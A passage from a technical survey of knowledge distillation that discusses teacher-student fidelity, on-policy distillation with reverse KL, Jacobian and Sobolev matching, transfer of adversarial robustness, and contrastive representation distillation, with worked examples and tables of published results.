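Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, looked for a link between accuracy and fidelity in language models. They tested Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and LLaMA-3 models with 1 to 8 billion on 19 tasks: six sets of maths problems, eight of commonsense questions and five of instructions. Distillation raised the average maths score of the smallest Qwen student by 10.4%, but that of the 7-billion-parameter student by only 0.2%.

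Students that agreed more often with their teachers did not do better. On the maths tasks, the rank correlations between agreement and performance ranged from −0.09 to −0.63, and two were significant. None of the correlations on commonsense questions was significant. "Performance" here probably means improvement from distillation, because the study also reports that "performance" falls as model size increases. Improvement depended strongly on size, so correlations that combine students of different sizes cannot isolate the effect of agreement.

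Ramesh and colleagues also compared the teacher's and student's written reasoning using BLEU, a score for overlapping sequences of words. In maths, the correlation between BLEU and performance ranged from −0.25 to 0.01 and was never significant. They conclude that students can gain accuracy without keeping the teacher's way of reasoning. However, BLEU measures wording, and two solutions can take the same steps in different words. A second measure, based on similarity of meaning, gave nearly the same ranking, but it also compares whole responses rather than individual steps.

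Students evidently still needed reasonably accurate targets from the teacher. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the teacher's logits lowered one student's maths score by 3.6%, and noise with a standard deviation of 5 lowered another student's score from 55.87% to 5.85%. However, bad targets would harm a student whether or not it normally copied its teacher closely.

A student language model can also differ from its teacher in how varied its answers are. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* distilled GPT-2 into DistilGPT2 on biomedical questions. In the usual procedure, the student trains on one response per question, sampled at random from the teacher's output distribution. Students trained this way gave less varied answers than the teacher.

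To see why, suppose that the teacher answers A with probability p and B otherwise, so the variance of its answers is p(1 − p). A student that fits k sampled responses to this question has an expected variance of

p(1 − p)(1 − 1/k)

A student trained on one response per question retains none of the teacher's variance, while two responses preserve half of it and five preserve 80%. Real students lose less variance because they also learn from similar questions.

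Using five responses per question instead of one brought the students' answers closer to the correct ones. It also raised the correlation between the teacher's and student's variation from 0.071 to between 0.138 and 0.152, depending on the method. A model fine-tuned without distillation scored 0.151, almost the same as the best distillation method.

Starting weights mattered more for the DistilGPT2 students than for the ResNet-20 students. Small random changes to DistilGPT2's pre-trained weights made the students less like the teacher and less like one another. Twenty students with the same starting weights and training text were almost identical, and their answers varied about as much as the teacher's.

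### Training on the student's own outputs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. The student usually learns to continue text that the teacher wrote, but after training it must continue its own text, including its mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

The mismatch can make small errors add up. Suppose the student has a probability ε of straying from the teacher's kind of text at each token, and never recovers. In a text of L tokens, the expected number off course is

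Σ (1 − (1 − ε)ˡ) ≈ ε L² / 2, summed over l from 1 to L

The approximation holds while εL is small. With ε = 0.001, about 5 tokens are off course in a 100-token sequence and about 368 in a 1,000-token sequence. If the student recovered immediately after each error, only one token in 1,000 would be off course. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) proves a similar worst case, in which accumulated error grows with the square of the sequence length. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) reports that students trained on a teacher's reasoning often differ from the teacher when they generate their own text, for example in response length.

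On-policy distillation is meant to avoid this problem by training the student on its own responses. The teacher computes how probable each token in a response was, given the student's text so far, and training moves the student's probability for that token toward the teacher's. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* contrasts this with reinforcement learning, where a student may learn that the answer "21" is wrong but not which step of its arithmetic went wrong.

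The loss usually changes as well. Instead of KL(p ‖ q), with p for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's, on-policy methods often minimise KL(q ‖ p), known as reverse KL. Consider a teacher that gives equal probability to two good answers and very little to a bad one:

| | Good answer A | Good answer B | Bad answer C | KL(p ‖ q) | KL(q ‖ p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
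| Narrow student | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.58 | 0.63 |
| Broad student | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.70 |

The usual loss favours the broad student, which gives a bad answer a third of the time, while reverse KL favours the narrow student, which nearly always gives one of the teacher's two good answers but almost never gives the other. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that reverse KL strongly penalises a student for answers that are improbable under the teacher, but hardly penalises it for never producing some of the teacher's answers. On-policy training with this loss can therefore improve a student's answers even when the student fails to produce much of what the teacher would.

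*DistillLens* (2026) reports that on-policy methods give better results than training on fixed text, but are usually slower. Ramesh and colleagues tested a method that took half of its training text from the student. On maths and commonsense questions, it did not differ significantly from the other methods overall. On instruction tasks, it clearly beat ordinary fine-tuning, while training on the teacher's text alone did not. These two methods also used different losses, so the source of the text may not explain the whole difference.

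On-policy training is now common. Fu, Huang and colleagues note that public reports on Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 describe it or close variants. On-policy training can also transfer a teacher's style of answering. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes an experiment in which a student learned its teacher's shorter reasoning without any reward for solving the task, and performed as well as before.

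On-policy distillation does not always work. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that it succeeds only when teacher and student have compatible patterns of thinking and the teacher has abilities that the student's training has not already covered. A teacher that scores higher than the student does not necessarily meet these conditions. The teacher may also give poor guidance on text it would never have written. According to *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026), this guidance gets worse as the student's text gets longer. The paper proposes training the teacher before distillation to continue the student's text, with rewards for correct answers.

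Some versions need no separate teacher. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) describes a method in which one model acts as both teacher and student, and receives extra information, such as a verified answer, when it acts as the teacher. The teacher and student can then disagree even with identical weights, because only the teacher has the extra information. As another alternative, *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) aims to reduce exposure bias without the computation needed to generate text from the student.

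### When a closer match improves accuracy

Let L be the share of inputs that only the teacher gets right, and G the share that only the student gets right. Then

student's accuracy = teacher's accuracy − L + G

L and G are both zero for a perfect copy, so copying more closely improves accuracy only if it reduces L more than G. With two classes, exactly one network is right whenever the two disagree, so L and G can be calculated exactly from the two accuracies and the agreement rate. The table shows the results for the film reviews in the experiments by Stanton and colleagues. All columns except the first are percentages.

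| Networks in teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Agreement | L | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.4 | 80.4 | 86.5 | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 81.8 | 81.1 | 89.8 | 5.4 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 82.2 | 81.2 | 90.8 | 5.1 | 4.1 |

Copying the single network perfectly would lower the student's accuracy by a percentage point, while copying the five-network teacher perfectly would raise it by a point. The CIFAR-100 results follow the same pattern. As synthetic images raised the student's fidelity to a single ResNet-56, its accuracy fell, but with a three-network teacher its accuracy rose slightly.

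Copying the teacher can help a student on some inputs and hurt it on others. Agarwal and colleagues found that distillation removed many more mistakes than it added. But on the jets where the independent student did better than the teacher, distillation pulled the student towards the teacher's mistakes. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) makes the point that a student's distance from its teacher can shrink while its error on the task does not. If the right value is 10 and the teacher's output is 8, a student that moves from 9 to 8.5 gets closer to the teacher but further from the right value.

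A weak teacher can still help when data are scarce. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, a teacher with 55.0% accuracy at classifying 196 types of car raised a student's accuracy from 70.2% to 73.8%, using 8,144 training images. On a food dataset with 75,750 training images, a teacher with 70.8% accuracy lowered the student's accuracy from 81.8% to 75.1%.

Fidelity can also be useful for reasons other than accuracy. When Stanton and colleagues distilled ensembles, the student with the highest fidelity was always the best calibrated, meaning that its confidence best matched how often it was right, though it was not always the most accurate. Someone who uses a student's probabilities to decide which cases need a human check might reasonably accept slightly lower accuracy for better calibration.

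*Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* proposes that researchers publish a short statement with each distilled model. The statement would name the intended use, the main score and the other abilities that matter for that use. It would also report how the student differs from its teacher under demanding tests and explain why any losses are acceptable. The paper cites a study of code models in which such tests revealed behavioural discrepancies of up to 62% that accuracy scores had not shown.

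The proposal sets no general limit on acceptable loss, and it allows a shorter statement for narrow, low-risk uses. It also does not treat every difference as a loss. For example, a student that refuses fewer harmless requests than its teacher has lower fidelity, but the statement would list this difference as a correction.

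## Matching the teacher's derivatives

Many functions can give the same output on one input. But someone who has the teacher can also compute how its output changes when the input changes slightly. Some methods train the student to match these rates of change as well as the outputs. The student then learns more about the teacher from each input, which should help when several rules fit the distillation data.

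### The Jacobian penalty

Suppose a network computes k outputs from an input of D numbers. Its Jacobian at the input x is a matrix with k rows and D columns, and the entry in row i and column j is

Jᵢⱼ(x) = ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ

Entry (i, j) of a network's Jacobian is the rate at which output i changes when input j changes and the other inputs stay the same. Each row is the gradient of one output. In an image classifier, the row for "cat" has one entry per pixel value, and a large positive entry means that a slightly brighter pixel would raise the cat logit. The size of the matrix doesn't depend on the network's architecture, so a small student can match the Jacobian of a large teacher.

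With T and S for the teacher's and student's outputs, the loss on one input is

loss = Σᵢ (Tᵢ − Sᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ (∂Tᵢ/∂xⱼ − ∂Sᵢ/∂xⱼ)²

where λ is the weight on the Jacobian penalty.

In the earlier example with two features that are always equal, the teacher's output is x₁, and matching outputs requires only that w₁ + w₂ = 1. The teacher's gradient is (1, 0) and the student's is (w₁, w₂), so the penalty is

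λ [(w₁ − 1)² + w₂²]

The difference between the student's and teacher's gradients is zero only when the student has the teacher's weights, so a single input is enough to determine them. The gradient includes the effect on the output of changing x₂ alone, which never happens in the distillation data.

### Why noisy inputs have a similar effect

Srinivas and Fleuret (2018), in *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching*, showed that adding noise to the inputs has nearly the same effect as the penalty. To see why, take one output and let d(x) = T(x) − S(x). Let g be the gradient of d and H its matrix of second derivatives. The noise ξ adds an independent, normally distributed number with mean zero and variance σ² to each input value. By Taylor expansion,

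d(x + ξ) = d(x) + g·ξ + ½ ξᵀHξ + …

The next step is to square this and average over the noise. Terms with an odd number of noise factors average to zero. The square of g·ξ averages to σ²‖g‖², because the noise in one input value is independent of the noise in the others. The product of d and ξᵀHξ averages to σ² d tr(H), where tr(H) is the sum of the second derivatives ∂²d/∂xⱼ². The result is

E[d(x + ξ)²] = d² + σ²‖∇T − ∇S‖² + σ² d tr(H) + terms of order σ⁴

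The noise therefore adds its variance times the squared difference between the gradients, which is the Jacobian penalty with λ = σ².

Srinivas and Fleuret's proof uses only the first-order expansion, so it leaves out the term with tr(H). That term is zero if the outputs already match, since d is then zero. It is also zero if both networks are piecewise linear, which is true of networks built from ReLU units (which compute max(0, x)) and max-pooling. For piecewise linear networks, the equivalence is still only approximate, because some of the noise is large enough to move the input into another piece.

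The omitted term can matter for smooth networks. Suppose the teacher computes x² + 1 and the student always outputs 0. Both slopes are zero at x = 0, so the Jacobian penalty is too, but noise raises the expected squared error from 1 to 1 + 2σ² + 3σ⁴.

In the two-feature example, the equivalence is exact. The student with weights (½, ½) matches the teacher on (1, 1). Noise might change that input to (1.1, 0.9), where the teacher outputs 1.1 and the student outputs 1.0. With σ = 0.1, the expected squared error is 0.005, which is σ² times the squared distance between the teacher's weights (1, 0) and the student's weights (½, ½).

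### Small changes and large ones

A linear network has the same gradient everywhere, so its response to a slight change also determines its response to a large one. This isn't true of deep networks. Suppose the teacher still computes x₁, but the student computes

x₁ − 2 max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 0.5)

When x₂ = x₁, the second term is zero, and it stays zero if either feature changes slightly. The student therefore matches the teacher's output and gradient on every input in the distillation data. But their outputs can differ after a large change to one feature, such as replacing the grass in a photograph of a cow. If x₁ stays at 1 and x₂ falls to 0, the teacher's output stays at 1 while the student's falls to 0.

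Noise with σ = 0.1 would reveal the difference in only about one sample in 5,000. Noise with σ = 0.5 would reveal it in about one in four, but adding noise that large is no longer equivalent to matching derivatives. Even large noise is unlikely to help much with photographs, because it changes each pixel independently and so hardly ever makes grass look like sand.

A theorem in *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks* (Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) leads to the same conclusion. The paper proves that for any outputs and gradients chosen at a finite set of inputs, some ReLU network matches them exactly. The paper uses this to show that a student can reach zero training loss, but it also means that a perfect match on the distillation data doesn't determine the student's function anywhere else. In the one-dimensional version of the proof, the network outputs zero everywhere except close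 to the chosen inputs.

A network's gradient can predict its loss poorly even when the changes to an image are too small to notice. Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, trained a student on CIFAR-10 to match its teacher's gradients. They allowed each pixel value to change by up to 8/255 of its range and measured the largest gap between the student's actual loss and the loss its gradient predicted. The gap was 4.9, compared with a loss of 0.235 on unaltered images.

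### The cost of computing Jacobians

For CIFAR-100, with 100 classes and 3,072 values per image, the Jacobian has 307,200 entries. Computing it takes one backward pass for each class. Training must then differentiate the student's Jacobian with respect to the weights. Srinivas and Fleuret processed only eight images at a time in one experiment because the computation took so much memory.

In practice, researchers compute only part of the Jacobian. Czarnecki and colleagues draw a random unit vector v, with one entry for each of the k outputs, and match the gradient of v·f(x). This takes one backward pass per network, and the squared difference averages to 1/k of the full penalty. Srinivas and Fleuret match only the row for the correct class or, if there are no labels, the row for the largest output.

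Shao and colleagues instead match the gradient of the classification loss with respect to the image. If qᵢ is the network's probability for class i, zᵢ is its logit, and yᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, this gradient is

Σᵢ (qᵢ − yᵢ) ∇zᵢ

The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels combines all the rows of the logits' Jacobian into one vector, but it is close to zero whenever the network is confident and correct. On those images, it contains little information about how the logits depend on the pixels.

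### Accuracy with little data

Srinivas and Fleuret trained a nine-layer teacher on all of CIFAR-100, where it reached 64.8% accuracy. They then trained four-layer students on parts of the same data. The table shows the students' accuracy in percent.

| Images per class | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 (all) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 5.7 | 13.9 | 20.0 | 37.6 | 44.9 | 54.3 |
| Labels and outputs | 12.1 | 27.0 | 33.9 | 46.5 | 50.9 | 56.7 |
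| Labels, outputs and Jacobians | 13.8 | 33.4 | 39.6 | 49.5 | 52.4 | 54.6 |
| Outputs | 10.7 | 28.6 | 33.6 | 45.7 | 50.2 | 56.6 |
| Outputs and Jacobians | 13.1 | 33.3 | 38.2 | 47.8 | 50.1 | 51.3 |

With five or ten images per class, Jacobian matching raised accuracy by about five or six points. With all the data, it lowered accuracy by two points when the students also trained on labels and by five when they didn't. The four-layer student may be too small to match both its teacher's outputs and derivatives, so that improving one match worsens the other. All the terms in the loss also had a weight of 1, and a smaller weight on the Jacobians might have avoided the drop.

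Some of the gain with little data may not come from the teacher. In another experiment, Srinivas and Fleuret trained nine-layer networks on labels with a penalty on the size of the Jacobian, which amounts to matching a Jacobian of zeros. A weak penalty raised accuracy from 64.8% to 65.6%. A strong one lowered it to 61.4%, but raised accuracy on very noisy images from 17.7% to 45.0%. Small derivatives can therefore help a network that has no teacher. The distillation experiment did not include students trained with this penalty, so we can't tell from it how much of the gain depended on the teacher's derivatives.

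The gains were smaller when the teacher had learned a different task. Srinivas and Fleuret used a teacher trained on ImageNet to help a student classify 67 types of indoor scene. They couldn't reduce the Jacobian loss when they used the networks' final outputs, possibly because the training signal faded as it passed back through the layers, so they matched derivatives of the activity in an early layer instead. With all the data, this raised the student's accuracy from 65.2% to 66.0%, compared with 71.4% for a student that had itself been trained on ImageNet.

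Czarnecki and colleagues call their version Sobolev training, after Sobolev spaces, in which the distance between two functions depends on their derivatives as well as their values. Knowing the derivatives can reduce the number of points needed to determine a function. A cubic curve has four coefficients, so four values determine it, but two values are enough if the slopes at those points are also known. The researchers argue that their method differs from regularisation because the teacher's derivatives add information about the teacher's function, including how complicated it is.

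"Sobolev Training for Neural Networks" tested fidelity by distilling networks that played the Atari games Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. The smaller student networks trained on part of a set of 100,000 recorded game states. On the remaining states, students that also matched the teacher's derivatives chose its most probable action more often, and the KL divergence between their probabilities and the teacher's was lower. The benefit was greatest when there was little training data. It was small in Pong, where the teacher usually gives all actions the same probability because the choice of action makes no difference until the ball is close.

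Sobolev training also reduced the error on six of seven mathematical test functions, often by orders of magnitude. The exception was Ackley's function, whose surface is covered in small bumps. With few training points, the slope at one point was a misleading guide to the surface around it, and ordinary training did better, but Sobolev training did better once there were enough points. *Global Convergence of Sobolev Training for Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2020) analyses the training of two-layer ReLU networks on values and directional derivatives.

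These experiments did not replace backgrounds or remove objects, whereas Wu and colleagues did when they tested derivative matching on data with planted shortcuts.

### Perturbations along the teacher's gradients

Adding random noise to images is an inefficient way to match the teacher's derivatives, because most random directions barely change the teacher's output. In *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2021) use the teacher's gradients to choose better directions. They draw a random weight between −1 and 1 for each class, compute the gradient of the weighted sum of the teacher's probabilities, and move the image a short distance along it. They then train the student to match the teacher on the altered image.

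In the two-feature example, this changes (1, 1) to (1 + η, 1), where η is the step size. The teacher's outputs on these two inputs are enough to determine the student's weights.

Nam and colleagues wanted students to learn from disagreements among the networks in an ensemble, which are rare on training images because all the networks fit the labels. Each student was itself a small ensemble whose networks shared most of their weights. On CIFAR-10, training on altered images made the student's Jacobian more similar to the teacher's, whereas random noise gave no significant improvement over ordinary distillation. The table shows accuracy in percent for students of four-network ensembles.

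| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 94.42 | 82.52 |
| Student without a teacher | 93.37 | 80.34 |
| Ordinary distillation | 93.98 | 80.51 |
| With random noise | 93.93 | 80.39 |
| With steps along the teacher's gradients | 93.89 | 81.88 |

The better Jacobian match on CIFAR-10 improved the student's probabilities but not its accuracy. The direction of the step also mattered, since accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 93.32% when Nam and colleagues used adversarial images instead.

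### Robustness to adversarial images

Adversarial attacks rely on gradients, so a student that copies a robust teacher's gradients might also become robust. Teachers are usually made robust by adversarial training, in which a network learns to classify altered images correctly. Shao and colleagues distilled one adversarially trained teacher and one ordinary transformer into ResNet-18 students on ImageNet. Their attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1.

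| Network | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy, attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 without a teacher | 68.7 | 2.0 |
| Robust teacher (ResNet-50) | 63.1 | 59.4 |
| Its student, outputs only | 66.3 | 1.5 |
| Its student, outputs and gradients | 54.2 | 37.5 |
| Ordinary teacher (ViT-S/16) | 77.6 | 24.6 |
| Its student, outputs only | 69.0 | 2.9 |
| Its student, outputs and gradients | 60.0 | 32.7 |

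Matching outputs alone passed on none of the first teacher's robustness. Matching gradients as well made the student much more robust but reduced its accuracy on unaltered images by 12 points. This drop can be avoided. A transformer student that already had 77.6% accuracy from ordinary training ended at 77.7% and classified 50.4% of the attacked images correctly.

The last row of the table is harder to explain as transfer, because the student was more robust than its teacher. One possible reason is that a confident teacher's loss has a very small gradient on most training images. A student that matches that gradient learns to keep its own loss nearly flat around those images, which would make it more robust whatever features it uses.

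Shao and colleagues also proved that a student is at least as robust as its teacher if the student's training loss is zero and both networks are linear over the whole region in which the teacher is robust. Real students with softmax outputs can approach the first condition but never meet it exactly, because the loss includes a label term that is always above zero.

Earlier, in *What it Thinks is Important is Important* (2019), Chan, Tay and Ong used robust teachers trained on a different task. They retrained only the teacher's last layer for the new task, then trained the student on labels and on the teacher's gradients. They trained a discriminator network to tell the student's gradients from the teacher's, and trained the student to fool it. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range, and attacks with more steps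 are stronger.

| Network | Unaltered | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Student of a digit classifier | 93.6 | 63.6 | 43.5 | Not given |
| Student of a Tiny ImageNet classifier | 88.7 | 52.5 | 45.1 | 43.0 |
| Adversarial training | 87.3 | 55.5 | 45.9 | 45.3 |

The second student was nearly as robust as an adversarially trained network, although it had trained only on unaltered images. The first student's robustness is less certain, because its accuracy was still falling steeply at 20 attack steps. It also can't have copied that robustness from its teacher, the digit classifier, which with a retrained last layer got only 33.4% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images right and 0.12% of those attacked with 20 steps.

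In a test on CIFAR-100, the student seems to have gained more from gradients that generally resembled a robust network's than from matching the teacher's gradient on each image. A student trained with the discriminator alone classified 16.0% of attacked images correctly, compared with 3.9% for one trained with only a direct penalty on the difference between its gradients and the teacher's. Training with both raised the figure to 21.7%.

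Another way to pass on robustness is to include adversarial images in the distillation data. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) traces this method to Goldblum and colleagues, who put such images into the KL term. In Shao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, accuracy under attack was 6.0% with ordinary distillation, 17.8% with gradient matching, 20.7% with adversarial images and 27.5% with the last two combined. Gradient matching took less computation than using adversarial images because it didn't require an attack on every training image.

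*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) argues from a theoretical model that adversarial distillation from a robust teacher fails when the teacher relies on robust features that a smaller student cannot represent.

### Recent uses

Gradient matching is still used to compress networks. *A Dynamic Knowledge Distillation Method Based on the Gompertz Curve* (2025) compares the distance and direction of the teacher's and student's gradients at their internal feature maps, after an extra layer gives the two sets of gradients the same number of channels.

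Derivatives also matter when someone uses a distilled image generator to search for an input. In *Inverse Design for Conditional Distribution Matching*, Meidler, Tolkowsky and Zuk (2026) adjust a sketch until the portraits generated from it have a chosen mix of ages or genders. They follow gradients through the generator, which takes less memory if the generator has been distilled to run in fewer steps. Their bound on the gradient's error depends on both the generator's output error and its Jacobian error, and they note that existing convergence results don't guarantee that either is small for a distilled generator.

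The teacher's Jacobian isn't always useful in training. *Mean Flow Distillation* (2026) compares two ways of training an image generator, one that sends gradients back through the teacher and one that treats the teacher's output as a fixed signal. The two gradients pointed in very different directions, and the paper concludes that its method trains stably only without the Jacobian.

For language models, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes four ways to improve robustness through distillation, none of which matches derivatives. They use a robust teacher, adversarial examples, altered training data or an ensemble of robust teachers. One difficulty with matching derivatives is that text can't be changed by tiny amounts the way a pixel's brightness can. An engineer can differentiate a model's output with respect to the vectors that represent its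 tokens, but a slight change to one of those vectors seldom corresponds to any other token.

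## Matching the teacher's representations

Each layer of a network turns the input into a new list of numbers, called the layer's representation of that input. Several methods train the student to match the teacher's representations in addition to its outputs or derivatives, in the hope that a student with the same intermediate results will also reach its answers the same way.

### Copying a hidden layer

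In *FitNets*, Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014) trained students that were deeper than their teachers but had fewer units per layer. Such networks were hard to train on soft targets alone, so the researchers first trained the student's middle layer to predict the teacher's middle layer.

The two layers usually differ in width. If the teacher's layer produces 192 numbers and the student's 64, there is no way to subtract one list from the other. Romero and colleagues therefore added a mapping r, which learns its weights along with the student, and minimised

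½ ‖u(x) − r(v(x))‖²

where u(x) is the teacher's representation and v(x) the student's. Even layers of equal width would benefit from a mapping, because the order of units in a layer is arbitrary, and the teacher's fifth unit may correspond to the student's fortieth.

In a convolutional network, a layer's output is a grid of positions with several numbers at each. If the student's and teacher's grids are both 8 by 8, a mapping from all the student's numbers to all the teacher's needs about 50 million weights in this example. A convolutional mapping needs only 12,288 because it uses the same weights at every position.

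After this first stage, Romero and colleagues trained the whole student on labels and soft targets. The student reached 91.61% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 2.5 million parameters, compared with 90.18% for its teacher with 9 million. The teacher's middle layer seems to have helped mainly by making training easier. When they trained the first half of the student on labels instead, the full network then failed to learn.

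A low loss in the first stage means that the teacher's features can be computed from the student's layer. That layer may also contain other features, and the student's later layers may use those instead.

### One matching pair among many

Tian, Krishnan and Isola (2019), in *Contrastive Representation Distillation*, argued that soft targets treat each class separately and so miss the correlations within the teacher's representation. Their method trains on pairs of student and teacher representations, both taken from the last layer before the logits. For every pair that comes from the same image, training uses N pairs that each come from two different images.

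A function called the critic, h(T, S), estimates the probability that a pair matches. Training adjusts the student and the critic together to maximise

E[log h] over matching pairs + N · E[log(1 − h)] over mismatched pairs

where E stands for an average. The student can improve this score by drawing matching representations together and pushing mismatched ones apart.

In most experiments N was 16,384. Processing that many extra images at every step would be far too slow, so the mismatched pairs come from a memory buffer that keeps a representation of every training image from earlier steps. For ImageNet the buffer takes about 600 megabytes. Reducing N to 4,096 changed the error rate by less than 0.1 percentage points.

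### The bound on mutual information

Tian and colleagues justify the method with mutual information, I(T; S), which measures how much one representation reveals about the other. Let

R = p(T, S) / (p(T) p(S))

This is how much more often two representations occur together than they would if they were independent. Mutual information is the average of log R over matching pairs. Since one pair in N + 1 matches, Bayes' rule gives the true probability that a pair matches:

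q = R / (R + N)

Taking logarithms,

log q = −log(1 + N/R) ≤ −log(N/R) = log R − log N

Averaging over matching pairs and rearranging gives

I(T; S) ≥ log N + E[log q]

Because q is a probability, log q is never positive, so the bound cannot exceed log N, which is about 9.7 for N = 16,384 with natural logarithms. Without the log N term, the bound would never be above zero and would be uninformative, since mutual information is never negative.

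The true q is unknown, so training uses the critic's estimate and includes the mismatched pairs:

I(T; S) ≥ log N + E[log h] + N · E[log(1 − h)]

This holds for any critic, because the added term is never positive and no critic can score higher than the true probabilities. The bound is looser, however. For example, if the two representations are unrelated, the best critic always outputs 1/(N + 1), so the right-hand side is about −1 even though the mutual information is 0.

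### The critic's formula

Teacher and student representations can differ in size here too. Two linear projections, g_T and g_S, convert them to the same size and then scale them to length 1. Their inner product s = g_T(T) · g_S(S) is therefore a similarity between −1 and 1. The critic is

h = exp(s/τ) / (exp(s/τ) + N/M)

where M is the number of training images and τ is a temperature, which was 0.1 on CIFAR-100. With M = 50,000, N/M is 0.328. At a similarity of 0.9, exp(9) is about 8,103 and h is 0.99996. At a similarity of 0, h is 1/1.328, or 0.75.

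The second value is far too high to be the probability of a match, since only one pair in 16,385 matches. The formula is based on noise-contrastive estimation, a statistical method that usually divides the exponential by a normalising constant, which the printed formula lacks. If the constant is M, the formula becomes exp(s/τ) / (exp(s/τ) + N). A similarity of 0 then gives 0.00006, the share of pairs that match, and a similarity of 0.9 gives 0.33. Both versions push the student in the same direction, because h rises with similarity in each.

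### Benchmark results

Tian and colleagues used CIFAR-100 to compare their method with ordinary distillation and 10 or 11 other methods on 13 pairs of networks. The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the pairs. "Middle layer" is the method from *FitNets*. All the students also trained on labels.

| Teacher and student | Teacher | Independent | Soft targets | Middle layer | Contrastive, other classes | Contrastive, any image |
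|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-40-2 to WRN-16-2 | 75.61 | 73.26 | 74.92 | 73.58 | 75.48 | 74.48 |
| resnet110 to resnet20 | 74.31 | 69.06 | 70.67 | 68.99 | 71.46 | 70.64 |
| resnet110 to resnet32 | 74.31 | 71.14 | 73.08 | 71.06 | 73.48 | 72.64 |
| resnet32x4 to resnet8x4 | 79.42 | 72.50 | 73.33 | 73.50 | 75.51 | 74.67 |
| VGG13 to VGG8 | 74.64 | 70.36 | 72.98 | 71.02 | 73.94 | 73.39 |

Matching a middle layer did worse than soft targets on 12 of the 13 pairs, and on four it did worse than training without a teacher. Contrastive distillation beat soft targets on all 13 pairs, by 1.1 points on average. Tian and colleagues report this as a 57% relative improvement, which is the gain over soft targets divided by the gain of soft targets over training without a teacher, averaged over pairs. The average falls to 40% without one pair, resnet32x4 to resnet8x4, whose ratio is 263% because soft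 targets barely helped there.

The last two columns differ only in the mismatched pairs. The main results use pairs of images from different classes, which requires labels. When the second image could be any other image, contrastive distillation did worse than soft targets on three of the five teacher-student pairs, and its average advantage fell from 0.98 points to 0.17. Much of the improvement for these teacher-student pairs therefore came from using the labels in a second way, not from the teacher. The bound also doesn't strictly apply when mismatched pairs exclude images of the same class, because its derivation assumes that the two images in each pair are drawn independently.

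On ImageNet, a ResNet-18 had an error rate of 30.25% when trained without a teacher, 29.34% when trained with soft targets from a ResNet-34, and 28.83% when trained with contrastive distillation from the same teacher.

Tian and colleagues also tested how useful the representations were for other tasks. They froze each student after training it on CIFAR-100, then trained only a linear classifier on top of it to classify STL-10 photographs. The contrastive student reached 71.6% accuracy, the soft-target student 70.9% and the independent student 69.7%. The teacher reached only 68.6%, so the representations that worked better here were not closer copies of the teacher's.

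Contrastive distillation can also work where soft targets don't naturally apply. A teacher trained on colour photographs guided a student that received only depth images, and the student then learned to label each pixel. It labelled 61.6% of pixels correctly, compared with 60.8% after middle-layer matching and 56.4% when it started from random weights.

### What the objective rewards

Suppose the distillation data are four photographs, each with a different cow on a different patch of grass. The teacher's representation depends only on the cow. The student could recognise the patch of grass instead and produce the teacher's vector for the cow standing on it. Every matching pair would then have a similarity of 1, and the contrastive loss would be the same as for a perfect copy. But if the first cow moved to the second patch, the teacher's representation would stay the same, while the student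 would produce the vector for the second cow.

The objective rewards the student for distinguishing inputs in a way that matches the teacher's representations. On these data, the student can do this as well by detecting the grass as by detecting the cow. A squared-error loss would have the same weakness.

High mutual information is an even weaker requirement. If two networks each give a different representation to every one of 50,000 training images, either representation identifies the image, so their mutual information on those images is log 50,000, or about 10.8 nats, which is the maximum whatever features the networks use. A network with random weights would probably reach it. Training instead improves how well one particular critic, based on linear projections, can separate matching pairs of representations from mismatched ones.

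The bound also does not explain why a contrastive loss should work better than others. *Distiller* (2021) shows that reducing the squared error between hidden states, or raising their cosine similarity, can also be understood as maximising a lower bound on mutual information. *Leveraging Superfluous Information in Contrastive Representation Learning* (2024) notes that, in contrastive learning generally, a higher estimate of mutual information does not guarantee better performance on later tasks. *G-DetKD* (2021) found that a larger N did not help when distilling object detectors, even though it tightens the bound.

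Students trained contrastively take on some of their teachers' traits, such as part of the teachers' invariance to colour. Data with planted shortcuts can show more directly which features a student uses, and Wu, Lubana and colleagues also tried contrastive training on such data.

### Later refinements

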